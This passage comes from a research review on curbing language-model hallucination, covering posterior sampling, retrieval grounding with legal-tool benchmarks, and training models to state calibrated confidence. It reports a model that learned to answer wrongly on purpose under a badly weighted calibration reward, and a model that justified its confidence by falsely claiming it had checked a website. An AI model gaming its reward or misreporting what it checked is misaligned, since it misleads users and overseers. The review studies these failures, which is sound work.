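That comparison probably overstates the benefit of averaging. The original model scored 38.2% on MathVerse without any of this training, so most of the gap there comes from the keep-the-best rule's poor score. Sun and colleagues also write that drawing more chains reduces hallucination, but their evidence is higher accuracy on MMMU, and they say elsewhere that the work doesn't address hallucination.

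In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a second model during training. Given a correct answer as a hint, this model writes reasoning likely to lead to that answer, and the main model learns from the reasoning. The paper reports consistent improvements on math, coding and science benchmarks, which again measure accuracy.

One project did measure calibration, with mixed results. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The version trained on posterior distributions had lower error than an alternative form of training in only two of seven comparisons. Once the probabilities were rescaled, it had lower error in five, though some of the differences were tiny.

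*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) directly targets factual errors. Earlier methods of this type let a model write a text and then cut doubtful claims, which can leave the text incoherent. This method instead samples whole texts from an approximate posterior, conditioned on the text scoring above a calibrated threshold. On biographies and math problems, it gave the same statistical guarantees as earlier work, with more useful output. It controls errors in the text it generates, but doesn't produce probabilities for claims a user might ask about.

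*Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) is about speech synthesis, where "hallucinations" are faults such as repeated or missing sounds, not false statements.

### A perfect sample of the wrong beliefs

Hu and colleagues say that their method "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM" and leaves hallucination and miscalibration unaddressed. This is because the reward for an explanation is p(XZY), the probability that the language model gives to a piece of text, so the sampler inherits the language model's errors.

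In the drug example, suppose the training text contains so many press releases about successful drugs that a language model makes the product for "the drug works" ten times as large as it should be. The three products become 0.80, 0.04 and 0.04, and the average rises from 47% to about 82%. A perfect sampler would reproduce the 82%, and using more computing power for sampling would only bring the answer closer to it.

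Conditioning on an answer causes another problem when the answer is false. If the question is whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and the given answer is "yes", a perfect sampler would write the arguments for "yes" that are most probable under the language model. The researchers in the arithmetic experiment had correct answers to condition on, but wrong reasoning still sometimes received very high probabilities, so they added three correct worked examples to the reward calculation to reduce the problem. Nobody could confidently supply such examples for a disputed claim.

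### The Explainer proposes and the Predictor weighs

In Bengio and colleagues' design, an amortized sampler called the Explainer proposes possible explanations. It can arrange its statements in a chain or a network, but it does not determine how likely they are. The Predictor estimates the probability that each statement is true, and then the probability of the original claim given which statements are true or false. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. The Predictor can also answer in one step, which is faster, but Bengio and colleagues expect such answers to be less coherent.

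This changes how explanations are weighted. The 2023 method gives an explanation more weight if the language model assigns its text a higher probability, while the 2026 design does so if the Predictor assigns its statements a higher probability of being true. Because the Predictor's training data separate facts from claims, a flood of press releases should affect its estimates less. That benefit depends on the Predictor's training succeeding, since the Explainer can't correct an inaccurate probability.

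The Explainer's choice of statements also matters less. Suppose it proposes "the drug works". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 50%, and gives the claim about the large trial 90% if the statement is true and 4% if it is false, which averages to 47%. Suppose the Explainer instead proposes "the small trial was flawed". The Predictor gives this 25%, and gives the claim 4% if the trial was flawed and about 61% if it was sound, which also averages to 47%. Any choice of statements leads to the same answer if the probabilities are consistent.

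A good choice still helps when the Predictor's one-step answer leaves out something relevant. That answer might be 61% if it doesn't account for flawed trials. Considering the statement about the flaw would lower it to 47%, and the training objective penalizes the difference between the two answers. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because the model misled by press releases could give 82% both in one step and after considering any statement.

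*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether current language models already have this kind of consistency without such training. In one item, three sources with different track records disagree about whether a textile plant will close. In separate conversations, each model estimated the chance of closure, the chance that one of the sources, a newspaper, was careful, and the chance of closure if the newspaper was careful or if it was careless. The correct chance that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The correct chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. Weighting these two figures by how likely each case is gives an overall chance of closure of 30.7%.

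On the main set of items, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own averages by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so drawing more samples wouldn't remove them. In all seven models tested, larger gaps went with larger errors, so the gap can serve as a warning even when nobody knows the right answer.

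Averaging didn't usually make the answers more accurate. The average of a model's own estimates was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, because those estimates also had errors. Potash had also told the models which possibilities to consider, whereas an Explainer would have to find them.

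## Giving the model documents to answer from

Retrieval grounding means fetching relevant documents and having the model answer from them. Even a perfect truth estimator couldn't identify a stranger's birthday from data that never mention it, but a model could find the date in a copy of her birth certificate. Supporters of retrieval grounding think many hallucinations come from missing evidence. A model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) don't reliably store facts that appear only a few times in the training text, and they can't store facts that are newer than that text or exist only in private files.

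Questions about rare facts can be riskier than questions about things absent from the model's training text. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented. The researchers suspect that real but obscure items leave enough traces in the training text to encourage a guess. A model given the right document can answer from it instead of guessing.

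Search works very well on subjects that the web covers thoroughly. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking can reach 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, which is near the ceiling because about 3% of the test's entries contain errors. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini scored 22% without search. OpenAI also tested its models on three sets of prompts that ask for longer factual answers. With browsing on, error rates for five models ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. With browsing off, in tests that included two more models, error rates reached 37.7%.

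Google's FACTS benchmark also suggests that search improves accuracy. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on a test that allowed search. The two tests use different questions, so the gap only roughly measures how much search helps.

Retrieval also works with existing language models, and developers can update a fact by replacing a document instead of retraining the model.

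### From a question to a cited answer

The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software turns the user's question into a search query and compares it with the passages in a collection. Many systems do this with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software puts the few passages that best match the query into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that draws on and cites them.

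Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to an open-book exam. Without documents, a model asked for the year of an obscure court decision may give a plausible but wrong year. A RAG system can look up the case in a legal database and give the model the recorded year.

A single lookup is enough when one passage contains the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it isn't enough. The question is which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played on *Married... with Children*, and the supplied documents list the film's actresses but not their television roles. An agent, meaning a model that chooses its own next steps, could read the list and then search for each actress.

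Fan and colleagues built an agent of this kind to check other models' citations. It writes a query, collects five candidate sources, opens a few of them in full and decides whether it has enough evidence. If it doesn't, it rewrites the query and tries again, for up to five rounds. Such an agent can recover from a bad first search, but it can also stop too early. SAFE, an older checker, always runs five searches and uses only the short extracts on the results page. On about 120 claims, the agent agreed with human graders about whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

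### What happened when lawyers' tools used retrieval

Law has some of the best evidence on retrieval, partly because vendors made strong promises. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of the companies' tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or left out the citations. The last row below is calculated from the others.

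| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but a lawyer who got a complete answer was about twice as likely to be misled if it came from Ask Practical Law AI. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Retrieval probably explains only part of the difference between GPT-4 and the two tools, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

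Companies have since changed their products, and later tests used different questions. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without knowing which product had written them. Three specialist legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist tools scored six points higher on average for the quality of their sources. When accuracy, sources and presentation were combined, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis+ AI was among the products, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so the results may overstate how well AI products for legal research perform in general.

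The two large vendors' tools did badly on a harder task. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states. Westlaw's survey tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query forced the researchers to cut the background they gave it. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers had helped develop, got 83%. It keeps the structure of the legal code and adds definitions and cross-references to each provision before a model reads it.

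### When the search finds nothing useful

Retrieval can fail when the search finds nothing relevant, when the model misreads a passage, when it answers from memory instead of the passage, or when the passage is false. A truth estimator would face versions of all four problems but might handle some of them better.

A search tool can return a close match even when nothing in the collection answers the question. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned a real case and attributed it to him. The researchers think the search picked this case because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the text often used the word "judge".

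Joren and colleagues studied what models do when the documents they are given don't answer the question. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labeled examples, so the researchers used it to sort larger sets of questions. In Musique, a test whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context.

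A model should ideally decline when the documents are insufficient and it doesn't already know the answer, but supplying documents made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Many of the additional answers were correct, but when the documents were insufficient, the models still tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined.

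Blocking every answer when the context is insufficient would also block many correct ones. The leading models in the study answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, often because they had learned the answer in training or could fill a gap in the documents. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Training models to say "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

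A truth estimator would lack the same evidence, but it could report a probability close to the base rate. It could also treat an empty search as weak evidence. In Afane and colleagues' test, Lexis+ AI answered "yes" to only 29% of the questions whose official answer was yes, and to roughly one in ten of the others. Suppose a claim about a state's law starts at even odds. A "no" from this tool should lower its probability only to about 44%:

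0.71 / (0.71 + 0.90) ≈ 0.44

A lawyer who reads the "no" as a finding that the state has no such law would be far too confident.

### Misreading the passage, or overriding it

Finding the right document doesn't guarantee a right answer. In Magesh and colleagues' study, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court decided. Another answer from the tool stated that a court had recognized users' rights to digital content they created in the game *Second Life*, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

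The *Second Life* error confuses what a court decided with what a company said. Bengio and colleagues' sorting step is meant to record who made each claim, which should help prevent such errors. But the software has to read a court opinion to sort it, and if it recorded the company's announcement as the court's ruling, the truth estimator would learn from a false record.

Models can also give too much weight to what they learned in training. Magesh and colleagues describe how this could happen when a special rule overrides a better-known general one. The training text may contain far more about the general rule, so the model may apply it even when the prompt includes the special rule. They don't measure how often this happens. Joren and colleagues describe earlier experiments that deliberately create conflicts between a document and what the model learned, for example by replacing a name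 in the document with a wrong one.

In an experiment like this, a model that answers from memory gives the right answer, so an instruction to always follow the document would sometimes make answers worse. Vals AI found that ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a judgment or law, then answered from what it already knew. Some of those answers earned partial credit.

A truth estimator also has to weigh its earlier evidence against a new passage. If it was trained on thousands of statements of a general rule, it could underrate a single passage about an exception.

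### When the passage is false

A model can read a document correctly, follow it and still be wrong because the document is wrong. Under Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, a context can be sufficient for a false answer.

Outdated law is a common example. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI which standard courts apply to abortion restrictions. It gave the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that had not been overturned, but that case described the old standard.

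Official reference works have errors too. Afane and colleagues took their answer key from a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months compiling. STARA found nine of the ten states that the survey listed as having programs that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits, and five more that the attorneys had missed. A retrieval system that answered faithfully from the survey would have been wrong about all five. After the researchers corrected omissions like these throughout the test, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so the 92% isn't comparable with those tools' scores.

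Bengio and colleagues' Predictor should handle this failure better than any other. It would treat the survey only as a record of what the attorneys wrote, so Maryland's own statute could still raise the probability that the state has such a program. That would work only if the Predictor had the statute and had learned how much to trust each source.

### Search on harder questions

Fan and colleagues designed *HalluHard* to test search on harder questions, because easy benchmarks are no longer very informative. It has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and coding, and another model asks two follow-up questions after each. The researchers told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside coding, their agent checked up to five claims from each answer against the sources. In coding, a model checked each whole answer for invented packages and functions.

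The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. Search lowered GPT-5.2-thinking's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on coding (29.0% against 25.7%), and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law (35.6% against 33.5%). Newer models have since replaced both.

The 30% is not the share of statements that were false, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, and a false claim copied accurately from its source does not count. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported bad references separately from unsupported claims, though one claim can have both problems.

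| Share of claims about research papers | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Content not supported by the source | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references but left many claims that went beyond their sources. One model, for example, correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. These errors occurred partly because the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap between them, so Opus's lower rate may partly reflect sources that were easier to read.

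Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer also appeared later in the conversation. By then, the first answer was one of the texts the model was working from.

### Checking the citation and judging the source

Retrieval splits the question of whether a claim is true into whether a source supports it and whether that source is right. Support is much easier to check. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two people grading claims for support agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, not much more often than a software agent agreed with them. The graders needed around ten hours for ten answers. The agent's searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the model. This was a small sample of answers about research papers, but it suggests that software could do much of the checking.

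Many users don't check at all. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts don't show that the tools are getting worse, since more people may be using them. Afane and colleagues also note that most of the cases reported earlier involved consumer chatbots.

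A grader who checks only whether the source supports the answer could approve the outdated abortion answer if the cited case described the old standard the same way the model did. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should instead ask whether the source gives legal authority for the claim, considering the source's date and jurisdiction and any relevant authority the answer left out. Lawyers have unusually clear rules for this. Higher courts prevail over lower ones, and databases flag decisions that are no longer good law.

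Even those flags can make errors harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software removed citations to flagged cases but kept the claims, leaving readers no citation to check for the statements most likely to be wrong.

Most subjects have no such hierarchy of sources, so someone has to judge each source on other grounds. A truth estimator could take the retrieved documents as context and return a probability that reflects how reliable they are. It would need to assess sources well to do this reliably, but a doubtful source could at least lower the probability, whereas a citation looks the same whether the source is right or wrong.

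## Training the model to say how sure it is

When no document settles a question, a model has to answer from what it learned in training, and some of those answers are much less reliable than others. People who train models to express uncertainty think a model contains information about how reliable its answers are, but ordinary training never teaches it to report that information. If they are right, developers can teach the existing model to state a numerical confidence in its answers.

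In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked three versions of a small model who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud, and all three got it wrong. Before any reinforcement learning, the model named Lisa Levin with 95% confidence. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. A version trained to report its confidence named David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence, noting that he wasn't a well-known figure in oceanography.

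Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes into its reply. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward the model for making this probability accurate. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, regardless of how sure the model was. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way. Its average confidence on a math contest rose from about 88% to above 98%, and it became more overconfident.

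### Labels from the model's own success rate

The simplest remedy is to train the model on examples of its own answers with suitable confidence levels attached. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) did this with GPT-3 on arithmetic problems. GPT-3 got many problems wrong that most people find easy, so it couldn't state its confidence accurately by copying how people express doubt.

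Lin and colleagues sorted the questions into narrow types, such as additions with a given number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 of each. The share it got right became the confidence label for every answer of that type. If GPT-3 got 30 right, all 100 answers would get the label "30%", including the correct ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 labeled answers.

The training questions covered only addition and subtraction. One test used questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", which GPT-3 got right far more often than the training questions. On this test, the fine-tuned model's confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better). Giving every answer the same probability, chosen to work best in training, scored 0.34, and using the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.37. But on multiplication and division, the fine-tuned model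 scored 0.155, about the same as the constant probability (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104).

Lin and colleagues point out a flaw in their labels. GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence label even if GPT-3 always answered it correctly.

### Wording that readers can use

Answers often run to several paragraphs, and people express doubt in words as well as numbers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) therefore defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. For example, a doctor who reads that a patient has Condition A with 60% confidence, and possibly B or C, can plan for all three. The doctor couldn't do that if the text said only "Condition A" or "I don't know."

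Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had another model summarize them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs identified a band as Alt-J and 5% identified it as Blur, the summary would express those levels of confidence in words or percentages. They then trained Llama on these summaries. In the second step, a reader model used Llama's text to forecast the answer to a related question, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader model assigned to the correct answer.

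Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the resulting text than from the text of a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. Some of the calibration advantage arose because the factual model had no way to express doubt. The reinforcement learning step is better evidence for the method, because it improved calibration and accuracy compared with using the summaries alone. The gains carried over to science questions and biographies.

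Hedged text can still mislead. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, who is South African, the trained model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Band and colleagues think the model was more accurate on biographies because it made less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues use a simpler reward that needs no reader. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

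reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for the claim "my answer is right".

Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The model then earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The squared term on the right is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, and its value there is *p*². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

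| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The reward also favors accuracy, because *p*² rises with *p*. A model that states its confidence honestly would earn 0.36 on average for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but only 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would earn nothing.

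A model that guesses a stranger's birthday gets an average reward of almost exactly zero if it states a confidence of 1/365, and about −0.99 if it states 100%. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward both answers equally.

If the squared error has too much weight in the reward, the model can do better by answering wrongly on purpose. With a reward of only the negative squared error, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.24 on average, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that reward, its accuracy fell to zero. Keeping the correctness term but doubling the weight on the squared error causes a milder version of the problem. An honest attempt then earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, where *p* is its chance of being right. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so the model still does better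 by giving deliberately wrong answers to hard questions.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this behavior in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions with supporting documents, after removing some of the documents.

| Accuracy by reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
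| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Negative squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With badly balanced rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the penalty barely reduced accuracy on one math dataset but reduced it to nearly zero on another. Tan and colleagues also identify the rewards that avoid this problem, and prove that all of them are equivalent to averaging over different penalties for wrong answers, plus a fixed bonus for being right.

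### Results inside and outside the training subject

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which each answer depends on two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense. A calibration error of 0.37 in the table means an average gap of 37 percentage points between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

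| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to think about uncertainty. That instruction lowered the error of the model with ordinary training only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

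The average makes the result outside the training subject look better than it is. The calibration error was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got only 12% of the questions right. Even so, 0.34 was far better than the 0.88 after ordinary training. On CommonsenseQA, the model was right 91% of the time but much too cautious, with an error of 0.30. The model with ordinary training did better there, at 0.09, because it was nearly always very confident and most of its answers happened to be right.

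The model's stated confidences could also be inconsistent with one another. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct one. Only one could be right, so the total should be at most 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, but on unfamiliar subjects they were often higher.

### Training confidence without losing accuracy

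The derivation shows that the best possible behavior under this reward is accurate and honest, but it doesn't show that training will produce that behavior. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried the reward on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model reached 52.1% accuracy on math, compared with 59.5% when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Ma and colleagues offer an explanation by proving that, if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right, the changes that most improve its accuracy conflict with those that would improve its calibration. Rewarding correct answers also reinforces the high confidence that tends to accompany them.

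Their solution is to reward the two parts of the output separately. The reasoning and answer earn a reward for correctness, and the stated confidence earns one for calibration. The target for the confidence depends on both whether that answer was right and how often the model was right across several attempts at the question. Across five math benchmarks, this lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning and was 4.3% higher than with the reward used by Damani and colleagues.

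Lee and Lee kept a single reward but had the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. The model loses reward for any gap between the two when its answer is right, and for being confident in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. After training on math, Qwen3-8B still had an average gap between confidence and accuracy (calibration error) of 17 percentage points on other subjects, compared with 22 under the earlier reward and 48 under ordinary reinforcement learning. The Llama model recovered some of its lost accuracy, reaching 56.7% on math.

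### Long answers with many claims

A single confidence rating for a whole biography isn't much use if the person's occupation is certain but the date of birth is a guess. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to split its answer into separate claims and give each one its own rating.

The first reward combined correctness and squared error over all the claims. The model became more accurate, but about 95% of its confidences were above 0.9. As training went on, most claims were correct, so high confidence usually scored well. The reward was also used to compare whole answers that made different claims, and those differences obscured how well the model had judged its confidence.

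Liu and Wang trained confidence separately. Software checked each claim against retrieved evidence, and another model rewrote the confidences, giving supported claims more than 0.8, inconclusive ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. They then trained Llama to prefer the corrected version to its original. Both versions made the same claims and differed only in confidence.

In a final stage, each supported claim added 0.4 to the reward and each unsupported claim subtracted 0.6, so including a claim raised the expected reward only if the claim had more than a 60% chance of being supported. This reward applied only to the words of the claims, not to the confidence numbers. When the trained model answers a question, the software can drop every claim below a chosen confidence and show the confidence beside each remaining claim. A higher cutoff makes the answer more accurate but leaves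 out more true claims.

The share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The results for confidence were mixed. AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original model to 0.667 on FactBench, another test of long answers, but fell from 0.691 to 0.676 on biographies, where calibration error rose from 0.124 to 0.189. The stage that trained confidence improved the ranking of claims on FactBench but barely changed calibration error, which went from 0.157 to 0.159. This may be because its labels had only three broad levels, which give more information about which claims to trust than about exact probabilities.

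*LoVeC* (2025) used reinforcement learning for the same purpose and reports that confidence training on long factual texts carried over to unfamiliar datasets and to short answers.

### Where the labels come from

All of these methods need a way to mark answers right or wrong. Damani and colleagues kept only math problems with numerical answers, because software could check them almost perfectly. Liu and Wang checked claims against evidence retrieved from the web, so a false claim would count as correct if that evidence supported it.

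A model trained this way learns the probability that the grader will accept its answer. That equals the probability that the answer is true only if the grader is right, and Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can carry over into the confidence estimates. For a disputed historical claim or a forecast about the distant future, there may be no grade to learn from. The model can still state a confidence, but it then relies on what it learned from other subjects, and in the tests above calibration got worse on subjects outside the training data.

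### Confidence in the question or in the answer

The "10 × 10" problem can also affect newer methods. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. If it assigns 90% confidence to every easy answer and 30% to every hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of about 0.81, which looks good. Yet its confidence scores cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

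This may explain some of Damani and colleagues' results. Their model's AUROC was 0.69 when every question came with both of the paragraphs it needed, and 0.80 on a set in which two thirds of the questions lacked one or both. Noticing that a paragraph is missing is useful, but it doesn't require checking the answer. But they also found that confidence varied more between different solutions to a question than between repeated assessments of one solution, so it wasn't only a measure of the question's difficulty.

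A model's confidence can be a weak signal of which answer to a question is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), models gave the correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a group of wrong answers that received almost no confidence when they came from a user and up to 60% when they came from the model itself.

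*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested how a small Qwen model's stated confidence changed when its answer was replaced. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", but Feilden was a politician. Across many such questions, replacing the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered its stated confidence. Its confidence therefore depended on whether the answer was the one it had given, even when both answers were wrong.

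Larger models can have the same weakness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88% and varied little. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right (correlation 0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. This was one unusual task, so the results don't show how these models behave on factual questions.

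Other ways of measuring confidence suggest that the confidence a model states leaves out useful information. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimated confidence from a record of each model's past attempts, which separated right from wrong attempts better than verbalized confidence, even among questions of similar difficulty for other models. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, grouped phrases with the same meaning, added up the probabilities a model gave them, and adjusted the totals using known cases. On text about financial markets, these estimates were better than the probabilities the same model stated when asked.

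### A labeled guess is still a guess

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes errors. Of 100 answers it gives with 60% confidence, about 40 are wrong. On SimpleQA, Damani and colleagues' model was 12.1% accurate after training with the calibration reward and 12.4% accurate after ordinary reinforcement learning. The calibration reward did give readers more reason to doubt the model's wrong answers.

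The model's explanation for the number can also be wrong. In the Jerlov Award example, the model justified its 25% confidence partly by saying that the Oceanography Society's website gave no information about the winner, but it hadn't looked at the website. A reader who believed this might have decided there was nothing to find, even though the low confidence was a reason to check the name.

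## Rewarding "I don't know": refusal training and changed grading

The model that named David W. Schiedek with 25% confidence could have said "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues think models seldom do so because guessing earns higher scores. Pretraining leaves a model with facts it can only guess at, and most of the tests developers use afterwards give no credit for admitting ignorance. If Kalai and colleagues are right, developers could prevent many hallucinations by changing what earns points, without building a new kind of model.

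### Why pretraining leaves errors

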